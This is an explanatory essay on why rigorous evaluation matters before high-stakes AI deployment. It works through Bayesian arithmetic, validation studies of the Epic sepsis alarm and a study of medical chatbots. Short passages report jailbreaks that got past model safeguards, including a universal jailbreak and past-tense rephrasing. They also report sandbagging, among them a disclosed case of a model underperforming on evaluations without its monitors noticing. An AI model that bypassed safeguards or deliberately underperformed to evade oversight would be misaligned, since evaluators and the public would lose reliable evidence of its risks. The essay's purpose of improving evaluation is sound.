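# Why rigorous evaluation matters when deciding whether high-stakes AI is safe to deploy

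## What a safety evaluation is and how it supports a decision to deploy

A safety evaluation is a test or study meant to show how likely an AI system is to cause a given harm. It can be as simple as a list of written questions with an answer key, or as involved as a week in which hired experts try to make the system misbehave, or a trial with real patients. People then use the result to decide whether to release the system, or whether to buy and use it. That decision needs more evidence when the consequences of getting it wrong are worse, so the amount of evidence matters most in high-stakes settings, where failure can kill, injure or do large or irreversible damage.

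### Who runs the tests and who acts on them

The companies that build large general-purpose models do much of the testing themselves. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the testing of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The model had to pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model does what its developers and users want, before OpenAI's own staff could use it. OpenAI also ran internal and external tests for jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. In a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor.

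Outside testers start later than the developer's own testers and see less. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research both tested Astra, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. The US equivalent of the UK institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see the model's underlying capabilities. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI site, counts eleven jurisdictions that now have a similar institute.

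Almost all of this depends on the developers' consent. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a scheme that lets developers give the government early access to a model for up to 30 days, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) stresses that they don't have to. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that the White House finalised the scheme in August. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the White House had not published the text. The same month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the UK institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. Most recently, six companies promised to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model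 safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Many hospitals and other buyers have no evaluation staff and use whatever scores they can find. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) describes these scores as looking rigorous, though they may be of little use for predicting where a particular deployment will fail.

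The developer usually decides whether to release a model, but governments sometimes intervene. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of one such case. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code exploiting one. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

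Nobody in that episode disputed that the bypass worked, but what it showed was an open question. Anthropic ran the same tasks on several weaker models, found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities, and concluded that the bypass had exposed no special capability. It also pointed out that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on such a finding.

### The parts of rigor

Rigor is the degree to which an evaluation's design justifies the conclusion drawn from it. Laws and engineering standards have their own definitions, but here rigor has five parts, and a test can do well on one and badly on another.

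A test has construct validity if its score measures what its users think it measures. Suppose a tester asks a model whether it would ever delete a user's files without permission, and the model answers no. The tester has learned what the model writes about deleting files, but not whether it deletes them when it has access to a real computer. The title of *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) summarizes this problem well. The answer is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the outcome of interest. Safety tests tend to use more than one layer of proxies. A vague idea such as "harmlessness" becomes a set of prompts, and the replies then become a single number. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calls this a proxy of a proxy. One remedy is to test for more ordinary explanations of the result, such as memorization or simple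 obedience to instructions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which grades safety studies, gives its best mark only to those that have dealt with such explanations.

External validity is whether a result holds outside the test, for other people, places and conditions. A developer might test a chatbot's refusals in English and find them solid. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report* that users can sometimes get past the same safeguards by writing in a language that was rare in the training data. The English result would be correct but a poor guide to how the chatbot would behave in a worldwide release. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies a related standard from psychological testing, that a score should predict how the system performs in real use.

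An estimate is precise when only a narrow range of true values is consistent with the data. If a chatbot complies with 2 harmful requests out of 100, the observed failure rate is 2%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%. With 200 failures in 10,000 requests, the observed rate is the same, but the interval shrinks to roughly 1.7% to 2.3%. Both intervals are valid only if the requests are a random sample of what users will send, which they rarely are. Few published tests report such a range. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on benchmarks, which are standardised tests for comparing models. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

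An independent tester has no stake in the result and enough access to determine it. The testing of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only partly met this standard. The UK institute found a universal jailbreak, one that gets past the safeguards in general and not just for a single request, after six hours of expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a system's defenses). OpenAI said that it had fixed the flaw and that its own external red-teaming confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not properly test the final configuration. The fix may well have worked, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's word for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to this kind of reliance on what it calls "institutional faith".

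The last part is reproducibility, which means that a second team following the same method gets the same result. Red-teaming is hard to reproduce because its findings can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model can use. Two competent teams could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model. A fixed list of questions is much easier to repeat, but it can produce the same score every time and still fail to cover most of the dangers.

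### The argument for rigor

The case for demanding rigor before a high-stakes release has four premises:

1. Release decisions rest on test results.
2. Weak tests often pass unsafe systems.
3. A pass increases how much people use a system and how far they trust it.
4. In high-stakes settings the resulting harm is large or cannot be undone.

If all four hold, a weak test can leave people worse off than no test, because it leads them to use a dangerous system more widely and less cautiously.

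Bengio and colleagues write that highly consequential release decisions by companies and governments "partially rely" on evaluations. Competition also affects these decisions, because a company that delays a launch for more testing risks losing customers to less careful rivals. If a company would launch whatever the test showed, a better test would not change its decision. The argument for rigorous evaluation therefore applies to decisions that a bad result could stop or reverse. The Fable 5 suspension shows that such decisions exist, although in that case the decisive evidence came from outside and after launch.

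There is good evidence that weak tests can pass unsafe systems, but not that they often do. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so anyone choosing by score would have had no reason to prefer the safer model. Measuring how often this happens would require counting the unsafe systems that passed, and incident reporting is too patchy for that.

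Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety, two fields with a history of friction, share a suspicion of weak tests. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 163 papers that engage across the divide between the fields. About three quarters of the papers from each side took up the theme that safety claims need evidence to have authority. A language model coded the papers for this theme, and no one checked its coding against independent human judgment, so the exact shares should be read with some caution.

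The premise about use and trust has the least evidence behind it. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* predicts that sound evaluations would raise trust and adoption, which it treats as a benefit, but it doesn't measure the effect. If the prediction is right, unsound evaluations should also raise trust, at least among buyers who can't tell the difference, such as a hospital without evaluation staff. Companies behave as though test results reassure people. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it told its users that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

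The risk of irreversible harm depends largely on how the developer releases the system. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off for everybody because it could control access to the computers the model ran on, although withdrawing a hosted model doesn't help the people it has already hurt. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, whose internal parameters anyone can download, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. In either case, scale adds to the damage because a small number of models underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, and one fault can appear in all of them at once.

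### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much the quality of a test matters. Suppose 1,000 systems come up for release and one in five is unsafe. That 20% is the base rate: how common the problem is before anyone runs a test. The test passes 95% of safe systems, which makes 760 out of 800. If it also passes 60% of the unsafe ones, another 120 get through. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that a system is unsafe given that it passed:

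$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.60}{0.2 \times 0.60 + 0.8 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.12}{0.88} \approx 13.6\%$$

A strict test that passes only 5% of unsafe systems would let through 10 of them instead of 120. The share of unsafe systems among those that passed would fall to 10 in 770, or 1.3%.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result counts as evidence. It is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is safe. For a pass, the ratio is 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, on the weak test and 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05, on the strict test. A ratio of 1 would mean that the pass provided no information. The weak test is fairly close to that, since a pass lowers the chance that the system is unsafe only from 20% to 13.6%. Both tests pass 95% of safe systems, so a developer whose systems were all safe would see the same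 pass rate from either and could not use it to tell the tests apart.

The risk that remains after a system passes depends as much on the base rate of unsafe systems as on the test. If only one system in 50 were unsafe, a pass on the weak test would leave a risk of about 1.3%, the same as a pass on the strict test when one in five is unsafe. So a long and relevant track record can make up for a mediocre test. A new kind of system has no such record, so its base rate is a guess.

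Whether 13.6% is too high depends on the stakes. Say that releasing a system brings a benefit of 1 whether it is safe or not, and that an unsafe system also causes a cost of either 2 or 20. Holding a system back brings 0. Release is then worthwhile when the chance that the system is unsafe, multiplied by the cost, comes to less than 1. The highest tolerable risk is therefore 50% when the cost is 2, and 5% when the cost is 20. Totals for the 1,000 systems look like this:

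| Policy | Systems released | Unsafe ones released | Net benefit at a cost of 2 | Net benefit at a cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release all, no test | 1,000 | 200 | +600 | −3,000 |
| Release if the weak test passes | 880 | 120 | +640 | −1,520 |
| Release if the strict test passes | 770 | 10 | +750 | +570 |

The weak test justifies release at the lower level of harm, though it barely improves on having no test. At the higher level, anyone with only the weak test should release nothing. The rigor needed therefore depends on the harm at stake, and so does the value of a stricter test. Moving from the weak test to the strict one gains 110 at the lower level of harm and 570 at the higher, where the alternative is releasing nothing. No test is strict enough for every purpose. If the harm from an unsafe system were 100, the tolerable risk would be 1%, and even the strict test's 1.3% would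 be too much.

The example also refines the four-premise argument by showing that a weak test causes no loss when the reader knows how weak it is. That reader compares 13.6% with 5% and declines to release. The loss of 1,520 comes from mistaking a pass on the weak test for a pass on the strict one. If the pass also increases use, the benefit, the harm and the loss all grow with it.

The model is crude because it sorts systems into safe and unsafe, when real risk comes in degrees, and it assumes later gains can always offset losses, which isn't true of a catastrophe. Both simplifications probably make the weak test look better than it should when the stakes are highest.

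### What testing before release can show

To use this reasoning on a real system, a decision-maker needs to know how often the test passes unsafe systems. The *International AI Safety Report* is a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Its February 2026 edition, which covers evidence published before December 2025, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards.

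They trace the gap to three limits. First, many benchmarks fail to measure the capability they claim to assess. In a multiple-choice test, for instance, a model can reach the right option by a shortcut, which inflates its score. Models can also do worse in an evaluation than they would elsewhere, which experimenters have observed and call sandbagging. Second, even a valid score is weak evidence of how a model will behave in use. In one medical setting, researchers examined more than 300,000 real interactions and found that models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. Third, testers cannot anticipate everything. For example, researchers have bypassed safety training just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense.

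Red-teaming avoids some of this because people can adapt their attacks to the system. But Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low, since testers often miss bugs, particularly when they have little access or time. There is also no established way to check a developer's own judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable before it releases a model.

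At least one of these limits has become more pressing since the report came out. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing. This happened when OpenAI pushed the model to evade them, and the company's other tests found Astra better behaved overall than its predecessor. Even so, a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is now weaker evidence that a model lacks them.

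Bengio and colleagues compare this with mature safety-critical industries, where a system often has to meet a numerical reliability threshold. Computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behavior. The people deciding whether to release a frontier model therefore have to guess the pass rate of unsafe systems, which the example assumed to be 60% or 5%.

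## The Epic sepsis alarm: adopted by hospitals before outside testing

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory reaction to an infection, and it damages the patient's organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. But the early symptoms are vague, and doctors often can't be sure that a patient had sepsis until afterwards.

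More than half of US hospitals and health systems use electronic records software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 to 20 minutes. When the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert appears on doctors' or nurses' screens. Version 1 was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts from the record, such as age, laboratory results and medication, and converts the sum into a risk. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

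Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis alarm, which came at no charge with software they already had. Epic also ran an "honor roll" program that paid hospitals for adopting predictive algorithms and making other technical upgrades. The news site STAT reported incentives of up to $1 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. The program required a sepsis model, though Epic pointed out that hospitals could use another vendor's or build their own. Hospitals had mostly Epic's own figures as evidence that the alarm worked.

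### What Michigan found in 2021

An external validation is a test of a model on patients from somewhere that played no part in building it. Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published one in 2021, covering 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalizations. They used three measures that come up in nearly all later work on the alarm:

- The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.
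- Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the alarm flags.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who turn out to have sepsis.

Singh's team found an AUROC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, the alarm flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18% of the total. It caught 843 of the 2,552 hospitalizations in which sepsis occurred, a sensitivity of 33%. Those 843 made up 12% of the flagged hospitalizations. Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that staff would have to evaluate eight people to find one case.

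By the same counts, sepsis occurred in 6.6% of all hospitalizations and in 5.4% (1,709 of 31,484) of those without an alert. The absence of an alert therefore gave nurses almost no reason to feel reassured.

Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the alarm flagged 183 whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time. The Michigan team considered this a poor result because it is only 7% of the cases. Epic cited the same number in its defense, saying in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Both descriptions are fair, but the alarm flagged about 38 hospitalizations for each of those 183 patients, so the benefit depends on staff still taking an alert seriously after dozens of others.

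Epic also called the study's configuration "hypothetical" and said a higher threshold would suit attending doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also make the alarm miss even more than the two thirds of sepsis cases it already missed. Raising the threshold would not change the AUROC, which summarizes how well the model ranks patients by risk across all thresholds.

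### Why Epic's own figures were higher

The two teams had measured different things, and Singh did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments apply inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Its AUROC therefore measured how well the model predicted sepsis that doctors recognized, dated to when they recognized it, but hospitals wanted to find patients whose sepsis doctors had not yet recognized. This mismatch is a failure of construct validity, and more data from the same three health systems would not have exposed it.

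Version 1 used antibiotic orders as a predictor, which probably made this worse. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the patient's score, and the alarm then flags a case the doctor already suspects. Machine-learning researchers call this label leakage, meaning that the inputs contain information about the answer.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested version 1 of Epic's model three times on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, each time cutting off the data at an earlier point. The earliest cutoff was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis).

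| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order suggesting that a clinician suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance when a warning would have told doctors something new. In 85% of sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis, so the difference between the second and third rows applies to most of these patients.

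Leakage is one possible explanation, and another is that a record contains less information early in a stay. To separate the two, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no clinicians' orders in it. Its AUROC also fell between the second and third cutoffs, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. On this rough comparison, the difficulty of early prediction accounts for more than half of the decline in Epic's model, and leakage accounts for some or all of the rest. Jenna Wiens, the corresponding author, said only that the team "suspect" that some of the data encode clinicians' suspicion, in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

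Version 1 also did badly outside Michigan. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. Within a six-hour window, sensitivity was 14.7% and positive predictive value was 7.6%. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, which found that the model performed worse in those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The model's behavior also changed over time. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts jumped across 24 hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

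### Version 2 and the arithmetic of false alarms

Epic's second version, released in 2022, replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and can pick up interactions between inputs. It also adopted Sepsis-3, a consensus definition of sepsis that researchers commonly use. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported that Epic had begun advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

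In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each trained it locally. They set the threshold at each site so that the alarm caught 60% of sepsis cases, then counted the false alarms.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold needed | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
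|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

This is an improvement over version 1, which had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14% on the same patients. The leakage also seems to be much smaller. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues, who ran version 2 at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in the Boston area, saw no drop under Sepsis-3 when they cut off the data at antibiotic or culture orders, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they cut it off at the first lactate order.

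Yet at Michigan, 87% of the patients flagged by the better model still did not have sepsis. The reason is the base rate. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom the alarm correctly leaves alone, so a specificity of 83% means that it flags the other 17%. Out of 1,000 encounters at Michigan, 41 involve sepsis and the alarm flags 60% of them, about 25. The remaining 959 do not involve sepsis, and it flags 17% of those, about 163. The positive predictive value is therefore 25 out of 188:

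$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.041 \times 0.60}{0.041 \times 0.60 + 0.959 \times 0.17} = \frac{0.0246}{0.1876} \approx 13\%$$

For half of the flagged patients to have sepsis at the same sensitivity, the alarm could flag only about 25 of the 959. That would require a specificity of 97.4%, higher than any of the four systems achieved. The AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common sepsis is. MetroHealth had the best AUROC of the four but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

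The 60% figure also somewhat overstates the share of sepsis cases the alarm catches. On Epic's advice, the test excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a completed blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable for them. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as cases without a usable warning lowers the sensitivity to about 42%. Perhaps nobody should expect a prediction for someone who is already septic on arrival, but a hospital that reads "60% sensitivity" will probably not realize that these patients were excluded.

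A harder problem is that nobody has a definitive list of who had sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same scores and the same 198,494 encounters, and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. When researchers use records to identify Sepsis-3 cases, they count only patients who had a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis no doctor suspected or treated therefore counts as not having had it. An alarm would be most valuable for those patients, but if it flagged one, the test would record a false positive.

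### One score per patient or every score

All the figures in the table of four health systems come from patient-level scoring, which reduces each hospital stay to a single result. Prediction-level scoring instead checks every score, or a regular sample of them, against what happened in the next few hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to version 2 at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston. The study covered 31,951 hospitalizations, 1,049 of them with sepsis. Staff could not see the alerts, so the alerts could not influence treatment.

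Patient-level scoring gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one. For the prediction-level analysis, Tuttle and colleagues went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. When they simulated the common hospital practice of muting repeat alerts for eight hours after the first, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suspect that early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis had muted alerts that would have come at the right time.

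The patient-level figure is higher partly because of how the method picks one score to represent each patient. Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. Suppose a patient sets off false alarms on Monday and Tuesday, then a correct one on Thursday, a few hours before sepsis begins. The method counts only Thursday's alert, although a nurse had to respond to all three. This is possible only because the analyst knows when the sepsis started, which nobody on the ward knew at the time. Patients without sepsis also stayed a median of only 4.7 hours, which gave the model little time to produce a false alarm for them.

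Some studies found better prediction-level results than Tufts did. Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour window, and Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 with an eight-hour window. Tufts used the general version of the model, without local training, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because its patient-level result was similar to the others. The hour-by-hour averaging at Tufts may matter more. Most sepsis there began in the first 12 hours, when scores also tended to be high, so pooling all hours gives the model some credit merely for distinguishing new arrivals from long-stay patients.

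The appropriate method depends on what the hospital does with an alert. If a nurse has to assess the patient after each alert, counting false alarms per prediction better reflects the nurse's workload. If the first alert puts the patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, counting them per patient makes more sense. Scoring per prediction also involves an arbitrary time window. With an eight-hour window, a warning nine hours ahead counts as false. At Michigan, the positive predictive value per prediction was 2% with a four-hour window and 13% over the whole stay. Neither method can establish that an alarm is useful, since that depends on whether the doctor already suspected sepsis and whether the alert changed the treatment.

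### Epic's advice to validate locally

TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a meta-analysis by researchers at Northwell Health of external studies of Epic's prediction tools. The sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. Epic replied that most of the studies covered its first-generation models, that the current sepsis model had done well in the four-system test, and that it already advises customers to validate and customize the tools locally, as the paper recommends.

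The advice is sound. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed one of 37. Epic suggested starting an initial evaluation at 25, which would have caught noticeably fewer cases at Michigan. Mass General Brigham followed the advice by training the model on about 250,000 of its own past encounters, then running it silently for more than five months and checking the scores before deciding whether to show them to anyone.

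Few hospitals have the staff for that. Some told STAT that they had seen benefits from refining version 1, but that the process took at least a year. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without validating them. According to Epic, more than 100 organizations were still using version 1 in August 2025, while 95 had moved to version 2.

### Whether patients do better

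An accurate alarm may not help patients if staff ignore it, and they often do. At one major health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of sepsis alerts in 2023, according to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. A mediocre alarm could still save lives if it prompted staff to re-examine a patient in time. Accuracy studies therefore can't show whether an alarm saves lives, and neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues tried to measure the sepsis alarm's effect on deaths. Most medical AI devices that regulators have cleared also lack evidence on patient outcomes.

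Epic has long said that the alarm saves lives. In 2021 it cited a 22% reduction in sepsis mortality at Prisma Health and a 7% reduction in sepsis deaths at Yale. A before-and-after study published in 2023 found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after the alarm was introduced. Dutta and colleagues question that finding because the study identified sepsis patients by billing code, and because a hospital paying more attention to sepsis will diagnose more mild cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if treatment does not improve.

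A 2026 preprint, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, avoids this problem by counting deaths among all inpatients. It covers one health system, with 86,884 encounters before the alarm became visible to clinicians and 14,254 in the four months after. A statistical model trained on the earlier period predicted mortality of 1.82% without the alarm, and actual mortality was 1.21%.

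That is a third fewer deaths, which seems implausibly large. Sepsis plays a part in about a third of hospital deaths, so if the alarm caused the whole difference by catching sepsis, it must have prevented nearly all the deaths involving sepsis. Something else probably changed too. The four months ran from late August to late December, missing most of the winter, and sepsis was less common than before, which suggests the patients were healthier. The statistical model was supposed to adjust for such differences but may not have accounted for all of them.

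The best evidence in the alarm's favor comes from a randomized study of version 1 in MetroHealth's emergency department. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, so it is much easier to attribute later differences to the alarm. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reported that patients whose alerts were visible to staff got antibiotics sooner, and Epic (2021) said these patients also had better outcomes. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors, so the study tested a workflow as much as the model, and it covered only one health system. Kamran and colleagues cite another study of the same model that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

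Research on other sepsis alarms has similar gaps. In the 2025 review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, only three of 11 studies measured clinical outcomes. One was a randomized trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alarm group got antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% in the control group. The best-known mortality result comes from a study of TREWS, an alarm developed at Johns Hopkins University. Deaths were 18.7% lower, in relative terms, among patients whose care teams responded to the alert within three hours than among patients whose teams didn't. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* rates the study at serious risk of bias, because teams may respond faster to patients who are more obviously ill, or on better-staffed shifts.

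Good outcome studies are scarce partly because they need so many patients. About 10% of the sepsis patients in the four-system test died in hospital. If an alarm could cut that to 9%, it would be well worth having. But a randomized trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference would need roughly 13,500 sepsis patients in each group, or 27,000 in all, and the four health systems together had 7,401.

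## Medical chatbots: high test scores and poor results with the public

A medical chatbot advises patients directly, whereas the sepsis alarm alerts doctors and nurses, who can overrule it. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll by the health policy organisation KFF, in which 32% of US adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. Bad advice at that point can lead someone who needs hospital care to stay at home.

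Language models do very well on medical licensing exams, but those exams don't test whether a person without medical training will get the right advice from a chatbot and act on it. In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published two studies that came closer to testing this, one of people using chatbots and one of a chatbot given written cases.

### What happened when people used the models

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults and asked each to imagine being in one or two of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to choose a level of care, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers,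 listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers preregistered the study, publishing their design and analysis plan in advance, so they could not pick the most striking analysis afterwards.

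When given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did better than these participants, with odds of naming a relevant condition 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate somewhat below half.

Participants with a chatbot chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. With 600 answers per group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is roughly plus or minus 5.6 percentage points, so the study could have missed a small benefit or harm.

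The 94.9% figure also overstates how useful the models were on their own. A patient mainly needs to know where to go and how soon, and the models got that right only 56.3% of the time, so even someone who always copied the model's choice would often have been wrong.

### Where the conversations failed

Some of the loss occurred before the model gave any advice. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 91% to 99% when they had the whole scenario. Participants often left out important symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, and in 16 the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. The missing symptoms came up later in only seven of those.

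The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

An even larger drop came after the model had replied. About two thirds of the conversations contained a relevant condition, but only about a third of the final answers did. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did barely better than someone choosing at random from the model's suggestions. Part of the drop in success occurred because the models listed more conditions and one match was enough to count as a success. Still, Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* quotes Adam Mahdi, who runs the Oxford lab behind the study,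 as saying that "people struggle to get useful advice" from the models.

Two cheaper tests would not have revealed the problem. For the first, Bean and colleagues took 236 multiple-choice questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built on medical licensing exams. Some models scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario even when fewer than 20% of their users gave the right answer for it. MedQA probably measures medical knowledge, but it lacks construct validity as a measure of whether a chatbot helps the public.

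The other test replaced the participants with a second language model that played the patient. In 300 of these conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, nearly twice the rate of real people. Their results were also a poor guide to which scenarios people found hard. Across scenarios, the results of simulated patients and real people were unrelated for naming conditions and only weakly related for the level of care. A developer therefore couldn't correct the test by subtracting a constant amount from its scores.

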